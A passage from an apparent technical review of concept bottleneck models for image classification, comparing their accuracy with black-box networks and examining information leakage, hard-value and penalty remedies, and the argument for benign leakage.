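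Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model used only eight concepts to separate malignant from benign skin lesions. On one collection of lesions, it ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network. On another collection, the figures were 73.6% and 82.1%. The paper describes both results as matching the original network, which overstates the second result, where the gap is 8.5 points.

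The loss was larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With 170 general visual concepts, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that the list was too limited for such fine categories. Replacing it with 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, raised accuracy to 60.0%. They used CLIP's text encoder to find the direction for each of these concepts.

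Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, had the language model GPT-3 write the list of concepts. They asked it for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and concepts that CLIP did not detect clearly in the training images. They trained each unit of the bottleneck so that its activity across those images followed CLIP's scores for one concept. The lists ranged from 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 to 4,505 for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

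The predictor built by Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 to 35 concepts per class. Its accuracy was 74.3% on the bird dataset, compared with 76.7% for the original network, and 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1%. They also tested the original network with an equally sparse final layer. Against this baseline, the concept model lost 1.7 points on the bird dataset and 2.4 on ImageNet but gained 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and they concluded that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy. This comparison helps separate the effect of naming from the effect of sparsity. But someone deciding whether to give up an unreadable network would compare the concept model with the original, because there is little reason to make a network sparse if its features have no names.

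In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) also used GPT-3, in their case to write 500 sentences about each class. They split the sentences into short phrases and selected phrases that fit few classes and covered different aspects of a class's appearance. They used CLIP's similarity between a photograph and a phrase directly as the concept score. Their baseline was a linear classifier that used CLIP's whole representation. Averaged over 11 datasets, the concept model was much more accurate than the baseline with one labelled image per class and slightly less accurate with the full training sets.

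| Labelled images per class | Concept model | Linear classifier on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All available | 85.7% | 87.4% |

We would expect this reversal if the restriction reduces overfitting. However, Yang and colleagues also set the predictor's initial weights to link each phrase to the class that GPT-3 wrote it for. With one image per class, their model therefore started with information that the linear classifier did not have.

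Accuracy is harder to interpret when a model uses a long list of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues proved that a linear classifier using random, meaningless concepts can match the accuracy of one with full access to the network's representation, provided there are at least as many concepts as the representation has dimensions. They therefore proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), such as 5, and later studies have adopted this practice or a variant of it.

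### Concepts taken from the black box

De Santis and colleagues thought concept lists written in advance might leave out what a task requires, or include things a network can't learn from the available images. For skin lesions, for example, language models had proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch". They instead built their mechanistic concept bottleneck by naming features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside the trained black-box network. This gave them 278 concepts for the birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

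They compared models by their count based on individual decisions, which they call the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. For one image and one class, let *u<sub>k</sub>* be the size of concept *k*'s contribution (score times weight), and *u*<sub>(1)</sub>, *u*<sub>(2)</sub> and so on the same contributions from largest to smallest. NCC is the average, over all images and classes, of the smallest number κ for which

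$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u_{(s)}\;\ge\;\tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k$$

De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. In one of their examples, the model correctly identifies a great grey shrike. The largest contributions are 4.64 for a black mask across the eyes, 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for black wings on a light grey body. They total 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. The first three add up to only 7.99, so this decision needs four concepts. If τ is 1 and no concept score is exactly zero, NCC equals NEC.

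At an NCC of 5, the model's accuracy was 73.7% on the birds, compared with 76.7% for the black box, and 72.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2%. Its balanced accuracy on skin lesions was 70.1%, compared with 75.4%. Allowing more concepts narrowed the gap only modestly. Averaged over six NCC settings from 5 to 30, the model trailed the black box by 2.5 points on the birds and on ImageNet and by 3.8 on skin lesions.

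Limiting the NEC to 5, instead of the NCC, made the most difference for the skin lesions, which have only seven classes. It reduced the number of concepts in use from 47 to 29 and plain accuracy from 72.8% to 69.4%. The black box scored 79.4%.

The autoencoder accounts for part of the remaining loss. When De Santis and colleagues rebuilt the black box's activations from the autoencoder's units, the network kept 96.6% to 98.4% of its original performance on validation images. The naming and labelling steps can reduce accuracy much more. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open-source model InternVL3.5 for both steps lowered ImageNet accuracy at the same NCC from 72.2% to 56.8%. InternVL3.5 wrote vaguer and more repetitive names, so only 1,768 concepts remained after duplicates were merged. The same switch lowered accuracy on the birds by only 2.3 points.

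Better labels might therefore reduce the accuracy loss further. To save money, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label 25 photographs at a time, and its labels agreed with the human bird labels 69% of the time. Showing it one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), lead author Antonio De Santis says that a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy remains and that black-box models still outperform his team's.

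### Matching images and class names through concepts

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the usual predictor with a second bottleneck for text. One layer converts CLIP's representation of a photograph into concept scores, and another does the same for the name of each class. The model multiplies the two sets of scores concept by concept, adds up the five largest products, scales the sum by the overall size of both sets, and chooses the class with the highest result. Shi and colleagues call this an NEC of 5, but the limit applies to each comparison between an image and a class, and different photographs of the same class can use different concepts. The measure is therefore closer to NCC in practice.

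With CLIP's large ViT-L/14 network, the model's accuracy was an average of 3.9 points lower than that of a linear classifier on the same network over seven datasets. The gap was 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on ImageNet, 6.5 on textures and 9.5 on the bird dataset.

These figures may understate the cost because the concept labels depended on the class. Shi and colleagues labelled the training photographs with an object detector, but they had it check each photograph only for concepts listed for the correct class and marked all others absent. De Santis and colleagues left an earlier model out of their comparison because labelling by class can teach a concept unit to recognise the class itself. When Shi and colleagues treated the unchecked concepts as unknown instead of absent, ImageNet accuracy fell by only half a point, but the detector had still checked only for concepts listed for the correct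 class.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares each model with its own unrestricted network. The losses come from the unrounded figures.

| Study | Images | Network | Limit on size | Unrestricted | Bottleneck | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint | Birds | Inception-v3 | 112 concepts | 82.5% | 80.1% | 2.4 |
| Koh and colleagues, sequential | Birds | Inception-v3 | 112 concepts | 82.5% | 75.7% | 6.8 |
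| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Birds | ResNet-18 | 112 concepts | 61.2% | 58.8% | 2.4 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Birds | ResNet-18 | 25–35 per class | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
| Same method, rerun by De Santis and colleagues | Birds | ResNet-18 | NCC of 5 | 76.7% | 58.1% | 18.6 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Birds | ResNet-18 | NCC of 5 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Birds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5 per comparison | 84.5% | 75.0% | 9.5 |
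| Shi and colleagues | Birds | EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5 per comparison | 84.3% | 82.8% | 1.5 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 25–35 per class | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Same method, rerun by De Santis and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | NCC of 5 | 76.2% | 62.2% | 14.0 |
| De Santis and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | NCC of 5 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5 per comparison | 83.9% | 81.9% | 2.0 |
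| De Santis and colleagues | Skin lesions (balanced accuracy) | ResNet-50 | NCC of 5 | 75.4% | 70.1% | 5.2 |

Limiting the number of concepts per decision hurts the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues most. Its accuracy loss on the bird dataset grew from 2.4 points to 18.6 when De Santis and colleagues limited it to about five concepts per decision. The mechanistic bottleneck lost only 3.0 points under the same limit. The two methods would look about equally good if compared only on their published accuracy.

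Progress since 2022 is also clearer at a fixed size. Several papers used CLIP's ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100, where its unrestricted accuracy is 70.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model lost 18.1 points with labelled concepts and 10.1 with concepts from text. The label-free method lost 5.0 points at its original size, but 13.6 when Shi and colleagues reran it at an NEC of 5. Shi and colleagues' own model lost 3.8 points with five concepts per comparison.

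The choice of baseline can hide a loss of accuracy. Three of the bird studies each report a loss of 2.4 points, but from unrestricted accuracies of 82.5%, 61.2% and 76.7%. The last two baselines are supposed to be the same publicly available ResNet-18. If that network can reach 76.7%, the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which scored 58.8%, may have lost closer to 18 points than 2.4.

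Some of the disagreement comes from the concept lists. Shi and colleagues tested a version of their model on datasets it had never trained on, with a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts and no limit on how many it could use at once. It identified 36.3% of the birds, compared with 62.3% for CLIP under the same conditions. The version trained on labelled photographs of the species identified 75.0% using 370 concepts written for birds. Because of that training, the vocabulary can't explain the whole improvement. Shi and colleagues suggest that the general list contains too few of the attributes that distinguish one bird from another.

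A retrained model was 38.6% accurate on the birds with 50 concepts chosen for their relevance to the species names, and 10.9% accurate with 50 chosen at random. In 77% of the photographs, none of the 50 random concepts was marked present. With 300 concepts, the random list gave slightly higher accuracy (72.4% versus 70.7%) and covered more of the photographs.

The accuracy loss also depends on the underlying network, and the network's unrestricted accuracy does not predict it well. Shi and colleagues built their model on five large networks whose unrestricted accuracies on the birds were between 83.7% and 86.7%. The bottleneck reduced accuracy by 9.5 points with CLIP, 5.9 with SigLIP 2, 4.5 with SigLIP, 2.1 with DINOv2 and 1.5 with EVA-CLIP. Some networks probably represent birds' visible attributes in a form that a concept layer can extract more easily. The ranking does not carry over to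 other tasks. On textures, the bottleneck built on SigLIP 2 was 3.1 points more accurate than the unrestricted classifier.

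## How accuracy is kept when concepts carry more than their names say

A concept bottleneck may lose little accuracy because its concepts are well chosen, or because of leakage, which means that its concept scores contain information their names don't cover. A person who reads "striped chest: 0.62" assumes the number describes stripes, but the predictor may also use other information in that number to identify the species. Some of the accuracy reported for concept bottlenecks depends on leakage.

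### How a score can hide the answer

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes leakage between concepts from leakage of the task label. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>* the encoder's score for it, and *Y* the correct output. The two kinds of leakage are

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

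In the first case, the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true value does. In the second, it carries more information about the output. Both definitions count only the excess as leakage, since some overlap is natural. For example, hooked beaks and talons often occur in the same birds, so even a perfect beak score carries some information about talons.

Very small changes in a concept score can be enough to identify the class. In an invented example, two equally common species, A and B, each show a striped chest in 60% of photographs, and the encoder can't detect which photographs those are. Its best score for "striped chest" is then 0.60 every time, which doesn't help the predictor distinguish the species. If the encoder instead recognises the species from the beak, it can output 0.62 for species A and 0.58 for species B. A predictor that subtracts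 0.60 and multiplies by 100 then gets +2 for A and −2 for B, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

Concept accuracy stays at 60% despite the change, because every score still rounds to 1. The average concept loss rises only from 0.6730 to 0.6738, while the log loss on the species falls from 0.69 to 0.13, so joint training strongly favours the leaky scores.

The problem appears when a user corrects the concept. If a bird of species B does have a striped chest, the user may replace 0.58 with 1. The predictor then computes +40 and switches from species B, the correct answer, to species A, even though the user's correction was accurate.

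### The first demonstrations and the hard-value remedy

Two papers drew attention to leakage in 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, by Margeloiu and colleagues, used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, it showed that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to that concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei and colleagues, showed that soft values let the predictor use information about other concepts or about the task.

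According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Margeloiu and colleagues also compared the three training schemes and found that independent training came closest to the intended behaviour, while sequential and joint training tended to put extra information about the image into the concepts. This is partly because the predictor in independent training is trained only on true concept values of 0 and 1, so it cannot learn what separates a score of 0.58 from one of 0.62. In sequential training, the encoder is trained without the species labels, but its scores still vary with whatever image features it uses, and the predictor can learn from that variation.

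In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the predictor. In the example above, both species would get a 1, so the hidden signal would disappear.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports new runs of these models on the bird photographs. With joint training, accuracy was 65.0% with hard values and 70.8% with soft values. With independent training, it was 64.4% with hard values and 63.9% with soft values. This pattern is expected if leakage accounts for much of the soft joint model's advantage, because an independently trained predictor relies little on leakage. On photographs of animals, however, hard values lowered accuracy by 1.6 points even under independent training. Rounding discards legitimate uncertainty as well as leakage, since 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1.

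Havasi and colleagues also developed an autoregressive version, which predicts the concepts one at a time so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. It reached 76.1% on the birds in the same runs. Much of the loss from hard values therefore came from treating the concepts as unrelated.

Hard concept values limit leakage but don't eliminate it. A jointly trained encoder can learn to mark a species by setting a rarely useful concept to the wrong value, which carries up to one bit of information per concept. The Oracle Impurity Score compares how well the concept scores predict one another with how well the true labels predict one another. A lower score means less leakage, and the hard joint model scored 4.31, compared with 4.69 for the soft one.

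### Why random concepts can work

Leakage is easiest to see when the concepts have no meaning at all. Many recent models start from a frozen image network that represents each photograph as a list *z* of *d* numbers. A linear concept layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W<sub>c</sub>* to get *k* concept scores, and a linear predictor multiplies the scores by a second matrix *W<sub>F</sub>*. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one:

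$$W_F(W_c z) = (W_F W_c)z = Wz$$

If the concept layer is wide enough, the predictor can undo the layer's transformation of the network's features. Suppose the network produces two numbers, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, and the best classifier uses *z*<sub>1</sub> + 3*z*<sub>2</sub>. The concept layer converts them into two arbitrary "concepts", *a* = 2*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> and *b* = *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>. The predictor can compute (4/3)*a* − (5/3)*b*, which equals *z*<sub>1</sub> + 3*z*<sub>2</sub> exactly. The accuracy is therefore the same as without the bottleneck, whatever *a* and *b* are named.

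Srivastava and colleagues extended this result to layers that are too narrow for a perfect copy. They drew the concept layer's weights at random from a normal distribution and asked how closely a linear predictor on top of it could imitate a classifier with weights *w* on the original features. The average squared difference between the two classifiers' scores, *E*(*k*), satisfies

$$E(k)\le \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \quad\text{for } k\ge d$$

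where λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The proof rests on a geometric fact. The *k* random concepts span a random *k*-dimensional slice of the *d*-dimensional space, and on average this slice contains a share *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*. The remainder produces the error. For a network with 512 features, 128 random concepts leave the bound at 75% of its starting value, 384 leave it at 25%, and 512 bring it to zero. Classification accuracy can recover sooner than the scores do, because a small error in the scores changes the answer only if another class overtakes the correct one.

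In the theorem, the predictor can use every concept for every class. Rebuilding a useful feature from random concepts usually requires mixing many of them, so limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) should lower accuracy more with random concepts than with meaningful ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with untrained concept layers of 512 to 4,096 units. They compared these layers with the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues and with their own model, whose concept labels come from an object detector that looks for each concept in the photographs. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 and, after the slash, average accuracy over six NEC settings from 5 to 30.

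| Images and network | Random concepts | Label-free method | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% / 77.5% | 84.1% / 85.4% | 88.6% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% / 47.2% | 56.5% / 62.2% | 65.7% / 66.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% / 62.0% | 60.3% / 67.9% | 73.2% / 74.0% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% / 40.1% | 31.4% / 52.7% | 60.4% / 66.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% / 73.4% | 53.5% / 69.1% | 75.8% / 75.8% |

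As expected, random concepts come close to the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a high NEC, but they lose accuracy as the NEC limit is lowered. The label-free model also loses accuracy, while the accuracy of Srivastava and colleagues' model hardly changes.

The last row shows that a low NEC doesn't prove a model is free of leakage. With five random concepts per species, the model identified 68.9% of the birds, 15 points more than the label-free method and only about eight fewer than the unrestricted network's 76.7%. The same test with CLIP gave 25.4%. The difference is probably because this ResNet-18 had already been trained to recognise these 200 species, so even a few random mixtures of its features are enough to tell them apart. An accuracy of 75.8% with named concepts is therefore less impressive on this network than it looks, because random concepts achieve most of it.

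Srivastava and colleagues' concept labels may also reveal the correct species, because their detector, like Shi and colleagues', searched each training photograph only for concepts listed for that species. Limiting the NEC doesn't prevent this leakage, since one concept that identifies a species is enough to predict it.

Limiting the number of concepts a predictor uses makes explanations more complete. Many concept models display the five largest contributions to a decision even though the predictor uses hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues found that keeping only the five largest weights for each bird species changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions, and 81% and 98% of the decisions of two other models. It changed 0.12% of the decisions of their own model, which was trained with an NEC of 5.

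### The linearity problem and its proposed fix

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept list of a linear model with either 2,500 random strings, such as "yeoxs", or words from an article on Roman law. The model was still more than 85% accurate with either list on ImageNet100, a 100-category version of ImageNet. They call this the linearity problem.

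The score for a random string still depends on what the photograph shows. Tapli and colleagues computed the similarity between each photograph and each string using SAIL, a model that represents images and text in a common space. Even a meaningless string has a position in that space, so its similarity to a photograph can be measured. The concept layer learns to reproduce thousands of these similarities from the image network's features, and the predictor recombines them.

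Tapli and colleagues say that two linear layers make the concepts mathematically redundant. This is true when the concept layer is wide and the predictor is unrestricted, but a narrow layer or a low number of effective concepts (NEC) still limits which classifiers the model can express. For example, ten linear concepts can't reproduce every classifier on 2,000 features.

They fix this by putting a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers in the concept encoder. The encoder learns to match SAIL's similarity scores, and because the ReLU is non-linear, the predictor can no longer merge with the encoder into a single linear step. With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points.

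The non-linear step on its own also lowers accuracy, even when the concepts are relevant. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, training the predictor to match both the correct labels and the class scores of an unrestricted linear classifier. This raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the unrestricted classifier. On Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the unrestricted classifier.

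The fix makes accuracy depend on the concept list, but it leaves a lot of leakage. With random words, accuracy fell 25 points from 85.5% to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 categories. The scores are still soft, so the predictor can use small differences between them. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models may encode label information outside the named concepts.

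They later combined stronger image networks with other image-text models and reached 96.1% accuracy on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for the unrestricted classifier. They ran the random-word test only with SAIL and a ResNet, so it remains unknown how much of the 96.1% depends on what the concepts mean.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a concept list before training. For each photograph, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is ln 100, or 4.61. On ImageNet100, the relevant list scored 3.66, the Roman-law list 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. The difference was much smaller for bird photographs, where the list of real bird attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman-law list 4.49. Judged by SAIL's scores, the bird attributes therefore fit these photographs only slightly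 better than legal vocabulary does.

### Accurate models with the wrong concepts

*Clarity*, by Panousis and Marcos, measures how often a model's active concepts are actually present in the image. They used the 312 bird attributes of CUB and the 102 scene attributes of SUN, a dataset of about 14,000 photographs, because both have human labels for individual images. They obtained concept scores in two ways, by training an attribute predictor on the human labels or by using CLIP's similarity between the photograph and the attribute's name.

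CLIP's scores on the bird photographs were close to chance. The larger of two CLIP networks scored a photograph with an attribute higher than one without it 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.9% for the trained attribute predictor.

Panousis and Marcos then added the gates that switch concepts on and off for each photograph, and compared three penalties for keeping gates open. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty adds up the gate values, while the ℓ<sub>0</sub> penalty estimates how many gates are open. The Bernoulli method gives each gate a probability of being open and penalises departures from a very low probability. They then froze the trained gates and retrained the predictor at several cutoffs.

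They score each model by its Clarity, the harmonic mean of its accuracy *A*, its precision *P* (the share of active concepts that are present) and its sparsity *S* (the share of concepts that are inactive):

$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{A}}$$

A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. For the bird data with the larger network, the table shows the most accurate listed model and the one with the highest Clarity.

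| | CLIP scores, ℓ<sub>0</sub> gates | Attribute predictor, Bernoulli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Precision | 0.153 | 0.538 |
| Sparsity | 0.837 | 0.966 |
| Active attributes per photograph | about 51 | about 11 |
| Clarity | 0.33 | 0.72 |

An ordinary average of the three parts would be 0.61 for the first model and 0.76 for the second, which would make them look much more alike. About 10% of the attributes are present in a typical photograph, so a model that activated attributes at random would have a precision of about 0.1. The most accurate model does only slightly better, since about eight of the 51 attributes it lists for a bird are present. It identifies the species well because the scores and gates contain useful information about the image, even though their names mostly don't describe it.

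Panousis and Marcos also ran the attribute predictor without gates and counted an attribute as active only if its score exceeded a cutoff. Raising the cutoff made the lists of active attributes shorter and more correct, but accuracy fell sharply.

| Cutoff | Active attributes | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 298 | 0.106 | 81.1% |
| 0.1 | 75 | 0.352 | 79.3% |
| 0.3 | 36 | 0.524 | 72.4% |
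| 0.5 | 20 | 0.653 | 61.7% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.767 | 46.9% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.878 | 15.4% |

This table alone doesn't show how much making concepts truthful reduces accuracy, because the number of active attributes falls at the same time. Comparing models with similar numbers of active attributes helps. At a cutoff of 0.7, the model uses about ten attributes with a precision of 0.767 and is 46.9% accurate. The Bernoulli model uses about 11 with a precision of 0.538 and is 77.5% accurate, almost 31 points higher.

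Some of that difference probably comes from choosing more informative attributes, and the rest may be leakage through the gates. Each gate takes its value directly from CLIP's representation of the photograph and learns from the species labels, with no penalty for opening on an absent attribute. The pattern of open gates can therefore help identify the species. Even the model with the highest Clarity may leak in this way, and precision reveals the leakage only when gates open on absent attributes.

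The precision figures for other methods need careful interpretation. Panousis and Marcos replaced the label-free method's concepts with the bird attributes and measured a precision of 0.0006 at 74.1% accuracy. Choosing concepts at random would give a precision over 100 times higher, so the rule for counting a concept as active probably doesn't suit that method's scores.

Panousis and Marcos tested whether Clarity matches people's judgement by showing 50 participants 30 bird photographs each, along with the active concepts and their contributions to the model's answer. Participants rated whether the model had classified the bird correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Each model's average rating, which the study calls trust, correlated strongly with Clarity (0.97) and precision (0.94). Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, though with so few models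 this could be chance.

The correlation with Clarity is based on eight models in two distinct groups. Models with a trained attribute predictor had an average rating of 0.79, and those with CLIP scores averaged −0.03. Almost any measure that separates the two groups would correlate strongly with trust. The experiment shows that people are more willing to believe a model whose concepts match the picture, but not that they can tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

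### Limiting what each concept can carry

Some researchers have tried to remove leakage during training by penalising the extra information. The minimal concept bottleneck of Almudévar and colleagues penalises *I*(*Z<sub>j</sub>*;*X*|*C<sub>j</sub>*), the information that score *Z<sub>j</sub>* carries about the photograph *X* beyond the true value *C<sub>j</sub>* of its concept.

For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is a squared distance that pulls the raw score towards +3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, so all photographs with a striped chest get nearly the same score. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probabilities 0.62 and 0.58 from the earlier example correspond to raw scores of 0.49 and 0.32. With this much noise, a predictor could use the difference to identify the species only 53% of the time. The encoder could move the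 two scores further apart, but that would increase the penalty.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method with deliberately incomplete concept lists. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two collections of images of simple objects, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carried little information about it. For the bird data, they kept 12 of 27 groups of attributes. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the scores removed, beyond what the concepts themselves explain.

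| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unrestricted network | 100% | 100% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy, ordinary concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 100% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy, minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 92.7% | 100% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy, minimal bottleneck, medium penalty | 46.0% | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
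| Accuracy, minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Leakage, ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Leakage, minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The first two columns are the clearest evidence that leakage can account for a model's accuracy. The ordinary concept bottleneck classified almost every shape correctly from concepts that barely predict shape, and its concept accuracy was 100%. Once the penalty removed the leakage, shape accuracy fell to between 25% and 30%. The autoregressive model with hard values had about the same shape accuracy, 24.2% and 29.7%.

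On photographs, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by only two to four points compared with the unrestricted network. Much of the leakage remained, however, so this result does not show how much accuracy a leak-free model would lose. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information from varied images remains difficult.

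In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, by contrast, penalizing the total information *I*(*X*;*C*) usually raised accuracy. The soft joint model's accuracy on the birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and its Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to 2.01. The hard independent model's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.1%, with almost no change in leakage. On aPY, another set of labelled photographs, the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the unrestricted network's 86.6%. Accuracy on the animal photographs rose in some cases and fell in others, by about one point.

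Different concept lists may explain why these results show gains where Almudévar and colleagues found losses. Their lists left out information that the task needed, so accuracy had to fall once the model could no longer get it through leakage. The accuracy figures in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* come from complete attribute lists, where the concepts can supply most of what the task needs and a penalty may mainly reduce overfitting. Models leak much more when their concepts are incomplete, and the penalty prevents only part of that leakage. When the experimenters removed the most useful half of the bird attributes, the soft joint model's impurity score rose from 4.69 to 16.29 without the penalty and from 2.01 to 13.26 with it.

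The method improves several models, but there is only weak evidence that it does so by limiting information. In measurements taken during training, some ordinary concept bottlenecks compressed the photographs more than the penalised versions did, although the penalty is meant to increase compression. Tests of six penalty strengths were inconclusive.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model whose scores carry information only about their own concepts loses the accuracy that the missing concepts would have provided. Someone who needs an accurate model will then go back to a black box with no concepts at all.

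Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft concept bottlenecks on the birds with different numbers of concepts under each of the three training schemes. Independent training lost the most accuracy as the number of concepts fell. This fits the earlier explanation that sequential and joint training can replace missing concepts with leaked information, while independent training mostly can't. With 22 concepts, taken from 7 of the 28 attribute groups, the independent model was 47.6% accurate. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%. The unnamed units form a side channel, which serves here as an extreme case of leakage.

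Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when two conditions hold. First, the extra information *R* must supply what the concepts *C* lack, so that *I*(*Y*;*R*|*C*) is close to the information gap *I*(*X*;*Y*|*C*). Second, each concept's information must be stored in a separate part of the representation, so that a user can change that part without affecting the rest.

The proposed way to get there is an additional training loss. During training, the true values replace all the predicted concepts, and the model must still identify the species. The lowest log loss it can reach under these conditions is

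$$H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) - I(Y;R|C)$$

The first term depends only on the data, so the model can reduce the loss only by making *R* more informative about what the concepts leave out. There is no such proof for the second condition, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to hold because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the true concept values where they already are is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

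The experiments give this some support. Several leaky models trained on the 22 concepts had stopped improving when a user corrected their concepts, and adding the loss made them respond to corrections again. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a network with this loss but did not train it directly to predict the concepts. Each of 22 chosen units still came to track its concept, ranking a photograph with the concept above one without it 81% of the time.

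The model with 500 unnamed units also looked interpretable by the usual measures. It predicted concepts about as well as the independent model. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched the independent model's top five, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics have not said by what measure such a model is less interpretable.

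When Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights, up to 98% of decisions changed, so the largest weights needn't determine the decision. Five hundred small weights on unnamed units can together outweigh five large ones on named concepts. The unnamed units must affect many decisions here, because the model is almost 26 points more accurate than the one without them. Running the same removal test on this model would show how many of its answers the named concepts can explain.

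A leak-free model with a short list of concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but a reader can still work out exactly why the model gave its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. A reader can't do this with a leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga, replying to a related objection, says that no model with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This confuses explaining why the bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer.

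The defence is strongest for models that store the extra information separately. It does not cover models that encode the species in small differences in a concept's score, such as 0.62 versus 0.58, because correcting the score also erases the species information. In one such case from Espinosa Zarlenga's own results, with only 9 of 85 attributes for the animal photographs, soft joint models trained with the additional loss were more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but their accuracy dropped as a user entered true values. The defence also does not apply to linear models that work equally well with random strings, since the named concepts may contribute nothing.

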